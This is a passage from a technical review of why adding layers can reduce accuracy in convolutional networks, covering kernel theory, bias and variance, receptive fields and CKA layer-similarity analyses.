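and reaches this minimum only if Θ is proportional to Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the data covariance. Such a kernel rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, which spreads the fitted noise thinly. Images are unlikely to allow an exact match. Nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness, which usually gives Σ⁻¹ some negative entries, whereas the entries of Θ_D are never negative.

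The bias falls as Θ aligns with β. More precisely, mixing any amount of the matrix ββᵀ into Θ never raises the bias. The proof shows that adding ββᵀ multiplies the bias for a given training set by 1/(1 + z)², where

z = (Xβ)ᵀ(XΘXᵀ)⁻¹(Xβ)

is never negative.

Two numerical checks on synthetic data gave a minimum at the expected depth. In one, the data covariance was the inverse of Θ at depth 50, and the variance was lowest at that depth. In the other, an artificial family of kernels came closest to ββᵀ at depth 10, so the bias was lowest there. Both checks confirm the algebra, but the best depth was built into each.

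The more informative test used the handwritten digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. Nichani and colleagues took 50 images of each digit and found a β that fits all 100 labels exactly. They then trained the linear CNTK of each depth on 10 of the images and measured its loss on all 100, averaging over 20 random draws. The loss was U-shaped in depth. They also measured how far Θ_D was from pointing along β, using

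g(D) = 1 − (uᵀΘ_D u)² / ‖Θ_D‖²

where u is β scaled to length 1 and ‖Θ_D‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Θ_D. This quantity is 0 if Θ_D is a multiple of ββᵀ and 1 if Θ_D ignores β altogether. It was also U-shaped, with its minimum at about the same depth as the loss. This time nobody had built in the best depth, although the task is very easy and its labels contain no noise.

Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) had reached closely related results in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, which studies linear regression where a matrix P rescales every gradient step, as in second-order optimisers. The trained solution has the same formula as the one above, with P in place of Θ. So in the linear model, adding convolutional layers affects the final predictions in the same way as rescaling the gradient steps of a single linear layer.

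Amari and colleagues also found that the variance is lowest when P is the inverse covariance, and the bias is lowest when P matches the structure of the target. Those two choices generally differ, and the structure of the target is usually unknown. In the model, the best number of layers therefore depends on the task and on how noisy the labels are.

### Capacity or preference

Nichani and colleagues describe their results as the effect of "increasing neural network capacity through depth". Their linear model points to something else.

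Capacity is the range of functions a network can fit. The linear CNTK with flattening can represent every linear function of the pixels at every depth, so its capacity never changes. With pooling, capacity grows at first. For a row of pixels, the table Θ_D has rank 2D + 1 until it reaches the full rank p, which happens at 14 layers for images 28 pixels wide. Further layers add no functions but still change the predictions.

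What depth changes is which of the available functions training prefers. Amari and colleagues show that the solution is the weight vector θ that fits the training data with the smallest value of

θᵀP⁻¹θ

With Θ_D in place of P, weight is penalized less in directions where Θ_D is larger. In a shallow pooling network, spreading weight evenly over many pixels carries only a small penalty. In a very deep one, smooth patterns are penalized no less than scattered ones, so the network fits the labels with whatever pixels happen to be lit in the training images.

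This supplies the missing step in the argument from zero training error to capacity. Training does not reach the good solution because another solution that also fits the training data has become easier to reach.

In one of their ResNet experiments, test loss rose when they enlarged the filters of 10- and 18-layer networks, which they attribute to greater expressive power. This looks like better evidence for capacity, but larger filters also change which solutions training favors. In the linear model, larger filters shift pixels further in each layer, so the links between pixels fade faster, much as they would with extra layers.

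### Limits of the model

The linear mechanism can't fully explain the nonlinear experiment with planes and trucks. That experiment used flattening, for which the linear kernel never links neighbouring pixels. A best depth also appeared with circular padding, for which the linear kernel does not change with depth. The ReLUs must contribute something that the linear model leaves out. Nichani and colleagues left the nonlinear kernel to future work.

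Infinite width is the more serious restriction. Arora and colleagues compared each CNTK with a real network of the same design and 1,024 channels per layer, trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation. With flattening, the CIFAR-10 test accuracies were:

| Layers | CNTK | Network with 1,024 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.47% | 59.97% |
| 4 | 65.52% | 60.20% |
| 6 | 66.03% | 64.11% |
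| 11 | 65.90% | 69.48% |
| 21 | 64.09% | 75.57% |

Between 6 and 21 layers, the kernel's accuracy fell by two points while the real network's rose by eleven. There may be a best depth, as the kernel predicts, but here the predicted depth is much too shallow.

One reason is that the kernel is fixed, so it leaves out the features that a real network learns. *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions* (2022) tested networks with 5,000 neurons per layer and found that the kernel predicted their test error well only at small learning rates. The best learning rate was often large, and at those rates the kernel mispredicted how the error depends on depth.

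The theory also takes width to infinity while depth stays fixed, so the ratio of depth to width is zero. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) notes that this limit describes only very wide and shallow networks, and that the approximation often gets worse with depth. The theory therefore tends to be least accurate for the very deep networks it is meant to explain.

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) present an approximate theory for networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*. In this theory, the training data reshape the kernel of a convolutional network locally, whereas Θ_D depends only on the architecture. They compared the theory with networks sampled at random in proportion to how well they fit the data, rather than trained in the usual way. The two agreed well for up to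 about ten layers and about a thousand training examples, but less well when depth and the number of examples were both large.

Other extensions keep the infinite width. *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks* (Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues, 2022) derives the kernels of ReLU networks with skip connections. Compared with the kernels of plain networks, these give more weight to local structure, and gradient descent can converge faster with them at finite depths.

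*Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022) shows that a classifier can still be accurate at infinite depth. Depending on the activation function, an infinitely wide and deep network assigns every image to the majority class, copies the label of the nearest training image, or approaches the lowest possible error rate as the training set grows. The result covers only the limit of infinite depth and does not identify a best finite depth.

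*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) studies fully connected ReLU networks, whose infinitely wide versions lose the ability to tell new images apart as depth grows. The researchers proved that the predictions remain useful if depth and training time increase at suitable rates with the size of the dataset. The depth at which a network becomes too deep would then depend on the amount of training data. The researchers also note that the effect of depth on generalisation in infinitely wide networks is not yet fully understood.

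## Depth, width and the amount of training data

The most common explanation for why extra layers reduce accuracy is that they give the network too many weights for its training images. If so, adding the same number of weights by widening the layers should also reduce accuracy, and a larger training set should allow more layers before accuracy falls. In most experiments, widening does not reduce accuracy. The prediction about training data is plausible, but few experiments have tested it.

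### Why more weights can lower the error

The idea that a network can have too many weights for its data comes from classical learning theory. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, gives a standard bound. With high probability, the true error of a model exceeds its training error by at most about

√(8 · V · ln(2em/V) / m)

where m is the number of training examples and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the model family can label in every possible way. For many models, V is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the bound loosens as a network grows and tightens as data are added.

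This bound is useless for networks that interpolate their training data. Networks can fit random labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that V is at least m. At V = m the expression is about 3.7, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

As networks are made wider at a fixed depth, test error can peak near the interpolation threshold and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Nichani and colleagues recount that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues demonstrated it on MNIST and Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues on CIFAR-10, both in 2019.

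Linear regression gives the simplest explanation. With n examples, p features and label noise of variance 1, the error that comes from fitting the noise is p/(n − p − 1) when there are clearly fewer features than examples. When there are more, its lowest possible value is n/(p − n − 1), the minimum from the previous section. For 100 examples:

| Features | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
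| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With about 100 features, very few choices of coefficients fit all the labels, and those few have extreme values because they must match the noise. With 1,000 features, many choices fit the labels exactly, and training finds one with small coefficients.

The same formulas show that adding data can increase the error. For a model with 200 features, the error from noise is 1.0 with 100 examples but 21 with 190, because the added examples bring the model close to the threshold. The subtitle of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper, "Where bigger models and more data hurt", refers to this effect.

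The table covers only the variance. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* reports that as networks get wider, bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls, so widening a network beyond the variance peak reduces both.

### Widening at a fixed depth

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measured how bias and variance change with width in fully connected networks with one hidden layer. For each width, they drew 50 random versions of the training set, trained a network on each, and compared the predictions. They used no weight decay, dropout or image augmentation, and usually kept training long after the networks had fitted every example. On MNIST, both bias and variance fell as the networks became wider.

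Even with the MNIST training set reduced to 100 images, where having too many weights for the data should be most likely to cause overfitting, both bias and variance fell as the network got wider.

The variance comes from both the choice of training images and the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Neal and colleagues separated these two sources by training 100 networks at each width, with ten random seeds on each of ten training sets. As width increased, variance from the choice of images rose slowly and then levelled off, while variance from the randomness of training fell by a larger amount.

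A linear model shows why. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training examples touch, and the other weights keep their random starting values. If the N starting weights each have variance 1/N, they add

‖P(x)‖² / N

to the variance of the prediction for an image x, where P(x) is the part of x that lies outside the span of the training examples. This term shrinks as the network grows. To extend the result to neural networks, Neal and colleagues had to assume that training always finds the same values in the directions that matter, which they call a strong assumption.

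A wider network can reach similar accuracy with less training data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) reports that a two-layer network 200 neurons wide, trained on all of MNIST, was about as accurate as one 400 neurons wide trained on 40 per cent of it.

Nichani and colleagues found the same with ResNets. Widening a network from 16 to 64 channels multiplied its weights by 16 and lowered the test error. Deepening the 64-channel network from 18 to 100 layers multiplied its weights by only about five but raised the test loss. The number of weights per training image therefore cannot explain why depth is harmful.

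In their width experiments with 100 MNIST images, Neal and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each width. When they used 0.01 for every width, the variance followed a U-shaped curve, which they attributed to the rate suiting some networks better than others. Nichani and colleagues used one learning rate for ResNets of every depth, so some of the rise in their test loss could come from a rate that suits shallower networks.

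### Extra depth at equal training loss

Neal and colleagues also varied depth at a fixed width. They trained every network to zero training error and a training loss of 0.00005, so differences in test error cannot come from a worse fit to the training data.

| Fully connected network | Test error | Bias and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | lowest at 3 layers, then rises quickly | variance rises roughly in line with depth; bias does not fall steadily |
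| With a skip connection around every two layers | lowest at 21 layers, then rises noticeably | both fall briefly and then rise |
| Started with dynamical isometry | rises by about 0.1 per cent from 25 to 200 layers | bias falls steadily; variance rises slowly |

Dynamical isometry is the length-preserving start that Xiao and colleagues used for their very deep convolutional networks.

The plain networks show that depth can hurt generalisation even when training reaches the target loss. However, plain networks of more than 20 layers took a very long time to reach it, and Neal and colleagues thought that training problems were still distorting the comparison, because bias did not fall as it should when networks become more capable.

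At equal width, a 200-layer network with dynamical isometry has about eight times as many weights as a 25-layer one, yet it did almost as well on new data. This suggests that most of the harm in the plain networks came from combining depth with ordinary starting weights. Variance still rose slightly with depth, as it does in ResNets.

Fully connected networks have no spatial layout to lose, so these results show that depth can do harm without any loss of spatial detail. Dynamical isometry almost removed the harm in these networks. The plain convolutional networks of Xiao and colleagues also had dynamical isometry and fitted their training images, but they still lost accuracy with depth if their starting weights were spread evenly over the kernel. Spatial averaging is an obvious candidate to explain the difference, although the convolutional networks were also much deeper, at up to 8,192 layers.

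### Does the best depth grow with the training set?

People often say that a very deep network is too deep for the amount of training data. Taken strictly, this means that the depth with the lowest test error should increase with the number of training images. Poor results from deep networks on a small dataset are not enough to show this, because the networks might do just as badly on a large one.

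Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, proved a version of this prediction. In the September 2026 version, the proof checker Lean has verified every statement. They fix a set of possible layers, all of the same width, and vary only the number of layers k. The error of the trained network, beyond what is unavoidable, is then at most the sum of two terms:

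error ≤ bias(k) + variance(k, n)

The bias falls with depth because deeper networks can approximate the target better. The variance grows with depth if adding layers keeps producing new functions that can be told apart, and it shrinks with the number of examples n. The best depth balances bias and variance.

In one example, a network with k layers trained on n examples has a bias of 1/k² and a variance of √(k/n). Their sum is smallest at a depth of (4√n)^0.4, which is about 7 layers for 1,000 examples, 11 for 10,000 and 17 for 100,000. Ten times as much data increases the best depth by a factor of only about 1.6.

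In this theory, greater depth is not always harmful. If every layer brings its inputs closer together, adding layers soon stops producing new functions, so the variance term stops growing and all depths beyond a certain point are equally good. The theory assumes that training finds a near-perfect fit, and it gives only an upper bound on the error, so the true best depth could differ from the one it predicts.

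In the closest experiment on images, Nichani and colleagues trained their ResNets of width 32 on 500 images per class instead of 2,500. They trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 500, which kept the number of updates similar. Test loss again rose with depth. They concluded that the effect is robust to sample size, but did not discuss whether the best depth had changed.

Even a careful comparison might have missed a shift in the best depth. In the example above, a fivefold cut in data lowers the best depth by a factor of only about 1.4, say from 18 layers to 13. Nichani and colleagues tested depths two layers apart in that range, but trained each network only once on the smaller dataset. Cutting the data is also less informative than adding more. A rise in test loss with 500 images per class could come from a shortage of data or from a cause unrelated to data. A rise that disappeared with more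 images would be better evidence of a shortage.

Comparing datasets of different sizes also does not establish whether more training data raises the depth at which error starts to rise. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. With the original ResNet design, test error began to rise somewhere between 110 and 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10, and validation error began to rise somewhere between 152 and 200 layers on ImageNet. These ranges overlap, and the networks differed in width and design.

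*Minimax Theory of Likelihood-Based Deep Learning for Speckle Regression* (2026) varies both depth and sample size in an experiment on simulated regression data, using networks 50 neurons wide. The differences in test error between depths shrank as the sample grew, and no depth was clearly best. This is consistent with the idea that more data reduce the accuracy lost to extra depth, but it is weak evidence about convolutional networks. With 4,000 examples, networks of every depth reached their lowest test error after 10 to 20 epochs and then overfitted slightly.

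For each of five datasets, Tareen and Tareen (2025), in *Optimally Deep Networks*, added ResNet blocks until the network came within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy. MNIST needed 2 of the 8 blocks of an 18-layer ResNet, Fashion-MNIST 6 of the 16 blocks of a 34-layer one, and CIFAR-10 11 of the 16 blocks of a 50-layer one. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both have 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels in ten classes, so the depth a network needs also depends on how hard the images are to tell apart. The full networks were still slightly more accurate on all five datasets (95.01 against 94.12 per cent on CIFAR-10), so these are the shallowest depths that met the one-point criterion, not the depths beyond which accuracy falls.

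A decisive test would train plain networks of many depths on several sample sizes, tune the learning rate for each, and check that every network fits its training data perfectly. If the best depth rose with the number of images, a shortage of data would explain at least part of the accuracy loss in deeper networks. If the best depth did not change, the cause would have to lie in the layers or the images.

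### Receptive fields and image size

One property of the images that could set the limit is their size in pixels. In a plain network, a layer's receptive field grows as

r(l) = r(l − 1) + (k(l) − 1) · s

where k(l) is the kernel width of layer l, s is the product of the strides of all earlier layers, and r(0) = 1. In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021) argue that a convolutional layer improves the network's answer only if it brings in new parts of the image. Once the receptive field of a layer's input is wider than the image, there is nothing new to bring in. They call the first such layer the border layer.

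VGG-16, a plain network with 13 convolutional layers, illustrates the rule. It uses 3 × 3 kernels and halves the resolution with 2 × 2 pooling after layers 2, 4, 7, 10 and 13. On 32-pixel images, the receptive field is 14 pixels after layer 4, 32 after layer 6 and 40 after layer 7. The next pooling step widens it to 44, so layer 8 is the first convolution whose input has a receptive field larger than the image. When Richter and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, linear probes stopped improving at layer 8.

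They then replaced the border layer and everything after it with global average pooling and a classifier. Test accuracy, averaged over ten runs, improved for every network they tried, including the plain VGG networks. So the last layers of these networks lowered accuracy, at least with 60 epochs of training.

The same calculation can be applied to the four plain networks of Kornblith and colleagues:

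| Network | Convolutional layers | Border layer | Layers from the border on | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-layer | 8 | none | 0 | 93.9% |
| 18-layer | 16 | 12th | 5 | 94.8% |
| 34-layer | 32 | 15th | 18 | 93.7% |
| 66-layer | 64 | 17th | 48 | 91.3% |

Going from 18 to 66 layers moves the border by only five layers, so nearly all the added layers lie beyond it. But the most accurate of the four networks has five layers past the border. The rule roughly indicates where extra layers stop being useful, but not the depth at which they start to reduce accuracy.

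Image size can affect accuracy even when the network and the number of images stay the same. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer ResNet designed for ImageNet on CIFAR-10 images at several sizes. Enlarging the images adds no information, yet accuracy rose from 84.64 per cent at 32 pixels to 92.79 per cent at 224, then fell to 86.77 per cent at 1,024. When they instead placed the 32-pixel images on a black canvas of 160 × 160 pixels, the later layers remained as unproductive as they were at 32 pixels. The size of the object relative to the receptive field therefore matters, rather than the size of the whole image.

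One result relevant to depth comes from comparing two versions of the same ResNets, both trained on 32-pixel images. The ImageNet version shrinks the image twice in its first layers. The CIFAR version does not, so its receptive field is about a quarter as large.

| | 18 layers | 34 layers | Effect of extra depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet version | 84.61% | 82.76% | −1.85 |
| CIFAR version | 91.95% | 92.21% | +0.26 |

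The 16 extra layers reduced accuracy in one version but not the other, and both used the same 50,000 training images, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference. The receptive field may not be the only cause, because early downsampling also discards fine detail, and the CIFAR version of the 18-layer network needs 14 times as much computation per image. Richter and colleagues did not report training errors for these networks, so the accuracy loss could come from poor fitting or poor generalisation.

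Receptive fields offer another explanation for why larger kernels raised the test loss of the ResNets of Nichani and colleagues, and why blocks did worse in the third stage than in the first. A 5 × 5 kernel expands the receptive field twice as much per layer as a 3 × 3 kernel. A block in the third stage expands it by 16 pixels along its longest path, compared with 4 pixels in the first stage. Both changes also add weights, but widening the layers, which adds weights without changing the receptive field, lowered the test error.

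In *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*, Richter and Pal (2022) tested the idea on ImageNet with EfficientNets, a family of networks whose skip connections let a signal bypass layers. Because of these connections, they used the smallest receptive field along any path. By that measure, some layers of the three smallest networks, B0 to B2, had receptive fields wider than their input images. Richter and Pal tried two remedies that kept the number of weights about the same. One removed late layers and widened the rest, and the other kept all the layers but shrank the image less.

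| Network | Image width | Original | Shorter and wider | Less shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 | 77.1% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| B1 | 240 | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| B2 | 260 | 80.1% | 80.7% | 81.2% |
| B3 | 300 | 81.6% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| B4 | 380 | 82.9% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| B5 | 456 | 83.6% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Making the networks shallower and wider, with the number of weights fixed, improved every one of them slightly. The reason is less certain. The widest receptive field in the original networks is 299 pixels, so B3, B4 and B5 had no unproductive layers by Richter and Pal's own criterion, but they also improved. Both remedies also require more computation, which may account for some of the gain. For B0, they increase it from 0.42 billion operations per image to 0.72 and 1.78 billion.

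Layers past the border are not always harmful. Nearly all the layers in Xiao and colleagues' 10,000-layer plain network lie past it, yet that network was more accurate than their 2,048-layer network with evenly spread initial weights. The receptive field cannot explain the difference, because it covers the whole image many times over in both networks.

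## How alike the layers are

According to the receptive-field rule, nearly all the layers added to extend an 18-layer plain network to 66 layers bring in no new part of the image. They might still learn something useful in training. One way to check is to compare the layers of a trained network, since a layer that arranges the images almost exactly as the previous layer did has probably contributed little. Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) to the study of neural networks as a measure for such comparisons and applied it to their four plain networks.

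### What CKA measures

Write a layer's representation as a matrix X and subtract the mean from each column. Multiplying X by its own transpose gives a table XXᵀ with one entry for every pair of images. The entry is large if the layer responds to the two images in the same way, and negative if it responds in opposite ways. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two layers' tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers. The linear version, which nearly everyone uses, simplifies to

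CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Both tables have one row per image, so CKA can compare layers with different numbers of channels and different grid sizes.

Some changes to a layer do not affect its CKA scores. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per activation. Rotating or reflecting all the points together does not change their dot products, so it does not change CKA. Renumbering the channels is a special case, and a sensible measure should not depend on channel order. Multiplying every activation in the layer by the same constant does not change CKA either.

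Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA. Older measures built on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for matching directions in two datasets, stay the same under any stretching that can be undone. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure can't tell apart layers with more activations than images, because it gives them all the same score, provided that no image's activations are a linear combination of the others'. The first layer of their plain networks has 96 × 32 × 32 = 98,304 activations, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

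As a sanity check, they also trained ten copies of a small 10-layer network from different random starts. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the best of the CCA measures 15.1 per cent.

### A high score for two different layers

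A high CKA does not mean that two layers hold the same information. Suppose four images pass through two layers. Layer X has one feature, and layer Z has three times that feature plus a second one:

| Image | X | Z, first feature | Z, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Every column already has mean zero. ZᵀX has the entries 12 and 0, so ‖ZᵀX‖² = 144. XᵀX is 4. ZᵀZ has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(36² + 4²) ≈ 36.2. Therefore

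CKA = 144 / (4 × 36.2) ≈ 0.99

But layer X gives images 1 and 2 the same activation, while layer Z gives them different ones. If images 1 and 3 belonged to one class and images 2 and 4 to the other, a linear probe on Z could classify all four correctly, while a probe on X could get only two right.

The second feature holds a tenth of Z's variance but lowers the score by less than a hundredth. The reason is clearer in terms of principal components, the directions along which the images vary, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of the components of X and Y, and uᵢ and vⱼ are the patterns that those components make across the images, then

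CKA(X, Y) = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

CKA depends on products and squares of the variances, so the largest components dominate it. If one component held 90 per cent of the variance in each of two layers and had the same pattern in both, CKA would be about 0.99 even if the layers had nothing else in common. If the second feature of Z were as large as the first, CKA would fall to 0.71.

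### Plain networks from 10 to 66 layers

The 18-layer network was the most accurate of the four plain networks, and the 66-layer network was the least accurate. For each network, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA between every pair of layers on the test images and drew the scores as a heatmap, with the layers in order along both axes.

In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Only the last 17 convolutional layers work on the smallest grid, so this run of similar layers starts before the last halving of the image's height and width.

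Because a high CKA can hide a real difference, Kornblith and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a logistic-regression classifier with a penalty on large weights, on each layer's activations. In the shallower networks, the probe's accuracy improved from layer to layer. In the 66-layer network, it stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Both tests indicate that the later layers did very little, and the probes show that these layers did not make the classes any easier to separate.

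The paper does not report training accuracy, so either overfitting or degradation could explain the idle layers. If the first thirty layers are enough to fit the training images, the later layers have nothing left to correct. If the network trains badly, the later layers may never learn anything useful, and the network will also misclassify many training images.

Probe accuracy levelled off in the 66-layer network rather than peaking and then falling. So presumably the network was already behind the 18-layer one in its first half, and the idle layers did not lose class information that the earlier layers had found. The extra layers seem to reduce accuracy by changing what the layers below them learn during training. That fits a training problem well, but a network that overfits could also learn worse early features.

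In the same tests, a 62-layer ResNet had no run of layers resembling its last layer. Its heatmap had a grid pattern because the outputs of residual blocks resemble one another more than they resemble the layers inside the blocks.

### Before training

Layers could also be alike because training never made them different. In Xiao and colleagues' theory of random networks, each layer of a very wide network near the fixed point multiplies the remaining differences between images by about the same constant. CKA does not change when a layer's activations all shrink by the same factor, so deep layers could have high CKA with one another before the first update.

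In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues published heatmaps comparing the layers of an untrained 18-layer plain network with one another, with those of a second untrained network and with those of a trained one. They also included heatmaps for deeper untrained networks but did not discuss what these imply for the idle layers. In the main text, they reported that plain networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 developed similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks. Training therefore changes the early layers, but this comparison does not show how much it changes the later layers of the 66-layer network.

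### The collapse of a 29-layer VGG

Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021) found a larger fall in accuracy in a second study of plain networks, *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and measured test accuracy of about 92 per cent with 11 layers, 94 with 16, 93 with 24 and 62 with 29.

For each layer, they wrote every image's activations as a weighted sum of as few other images' activations as possible. The weights form a table that links each image to the most closely related ones. They then compared layers by applying CKA to these tables instead of using linear CKA. In the 11-layer network, most layers were distinct. At 16 layers, the last few began to form blocks of very similar layers, and at 29 the blocks were prominent.

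A failure to train looks more likely than overfitting as the cause of the drop to 62 per cent, though Saini and colleagues report no training accuracy. They call the drop "symptomatic of overfitting" and read the blocks as a sign that the network was too large for its data. But the 29-layer network needed 160 epochs to reach its best performance, while 100 were enough for every other network in the study. Its learning rate also started at 0.1, at which the 56-layer plain network of Li and colleagues trained badly. Plain networks of this depth do not always collapse, since the 34-layer network of Kornblith and colleagues did not. The plain networks of Xiao and colleagues did almost as badly on new images despite fitting all their training images, but at a depth of 2,048 layers.

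The blocks do not settle the question, because they also appeared in networks that stayed accurate as they got deeper. In the same study, ResNets with 36, 53 and 104 layers all developed blocks, and their accuracies were 94, 94 and 93 per cent. The plain networks, which also developed blocks, lost about 30 points.

Blocks can also be a sign of too little training. Saini and colleagues followed a 28-layer ResNet, twice the usual width, through 100 epochs of training. After the first epoch, when the network was about 35 per cent accurate, a single block covered roughly its first two thirds. As accuracy rose to 95 per cent, smaller blocks replaced the large one.

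### Block structure in large ResNets

The most thorough work on similar layers concerns ResNets. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many depths and widths on CIFAR-10, with ten random starts each. They computed CKA between all layers on the test images, averaging over small batches because the activations of a large network do not fit in memory. In small networks, the skip connections produced a checkerboard pattern in the heatmap. Very deep or very wide networks also showed a large square of high similarity, usually in the last two of the three stages. The square marks a long run of almost identical layers, which they named the block structure. Its size and position varied from run to run, but it appeared every time in the deep and wide networks that they checked across five random starts.

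Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the block structure depends on the size of the network or on its size relative to the training set. They trained the same architectures on smaller fractions of CIFAR-10, keeping the classes balanced. With less data, the block structure appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had shown none on the full dataset. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, it appeared only at greater depths than on CIFAR-10. They concluded that it arises in networks that are heavily over-parameterised for their training data. Saini and colleagues saw something similar with their own measure in a 36-layer ResNet, where the blocks in the first half of the network were clearest when they trained it on 5 per cent of the images.

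This sounds like support for the view that extra depth overfits, but the accuracies point the other way. A second paper from the same group compares four CIFAR-10 architectures, two with block structure and two without. Their test accuracies, as listed in 2020, were:

| ResNet | Block structure | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 44 layers, standard width | no | 94.0% |
| 110 layers, standard width | yes | 94.3% |
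| 38 layers, 2 × width | no | 95.1% |
| 38 layers, 10 × width | yes | 95.7% |

In both pairs, the network with block structure was slightly more accurate. Block structure may mark a network that is larger than it needs to be, but it does not by itself mark one that generalises worse. It also appears when the extra weights come from width, which rarely reduces accuracy. (On width the two groups disagree. Saini and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in 64-layer ResNets at 2, 6 and 10 times the standard width, though their measure and their range of widths differed.)

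The layers inside a block add little to the network's answer. The accuracy of linear probes rose steadily through networks without block structure, but hardly improved inside a block. Nguyen and colleagues also deleted residual blocks one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting residual blocks from the middle stage barely changed test accuracy in networks with block structure, but lowered it in networks without.

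Still, the similar layers are not copies of one another. About the same share of ReLUs had non-zero output inside and outside the block, so each layer was applying a non-linear function to its input. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) likewise treats high CKA between late layers as evidence that they refine the features very little, but not as proof that any of them computes the identity. A trained network with idle layers has therefore not found the identity solution that He and colleagues constructed, even if its heatmap looks as though it has.

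There is less evidence for plain networks. Nguyen and colleagues removed the skip connections from their CIFAR-10 ResNets and again saw block structure emerge as the networks became wider. They did not show deeper versions, because deep networks without skip connections did not perform well. The evidence linking block structure to training set size therefore comes from ResNets, and nobody in this line of work has tested the link on a deep plain network like the 66-layer one.

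### A few images behind the block

In their 2020 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues also traced the block structure to the first principal component. In layers inside the block, this component accounted for most of the variance and followed nearly the same pattern across the images in every layer. When they removed it from the representations, the block almost disappeared from the heatmap. In networks without block structure, the first component accounted for much less of the variance, and removing it made little difference.

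The dominant component was the same from layer to layer within one network, but very different between two networks trained from different random starts. This was puzzling, because a component that reflected the content of the images should presumably appear in both networks. One that reflected noise would look like overfitting.

The block structure comes from a small group of test images. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, measured how far each image lies along the first component. Most lay close to zero, but some were orders of magnitude further out than the median image. These dominant images were the same in every layer of the block, and they looked alike. In one 164-layer ResNet they all had blue backgrounds, and in another with a different random initialization they had white ones. In networks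 trained on tissue scans, they shared features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

Several experiments tie the block structure to these images:

- When the researchers left out the 10 per cent most dominant images and recomputed CKA, the block structure vanished in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1 per cent was enough.
- Dominant images produced far larger activations inside the block than a typical image did. A solid-colour image, made by repeating the top left pixel of a dominant image, produced even larger ones. Solid blue strongly activated the network that preferred blue backgrounds, but solid white did not.
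- Random changes to the colours of the training images weakened the block structure.

The pattern forms early in training. In a 110-layer ResNet, some of it was visible after one epoch, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300. The underlying representations kept changing, however, and the group of dominant images did not settle until much later in training.

In the experiment most relevant to the loss of accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss whenever the first component of a layer held more than 20 per cent of its variance. The block structure disappeared and test accuracy did not fall. Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100 and with small training sets. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches, also removed the block structure. Smaller batches and starting from a network already trained on other data generally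 weakened it. The researchers warn that such changes to training can affect accuracy in other ways, so the small gains do not prove that block structure is harmful.

So in ResNets, the similarity between layers in a heatmap can depend on how the network treats a few hundred images with plain backgrounds. It is unknown whether this explains the heatmap of the 66-layer plain network, but recomputing CKA without the images furthest along the first component would be an easy way to check. If the similarity disappeared, the linear probes would still be evidence of idle layers, but the heatmap would add little.

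### Can one trust CKA?

The two best-known criticisms of CKA are that it misses changes that matter and that it reacts to changes that do not.

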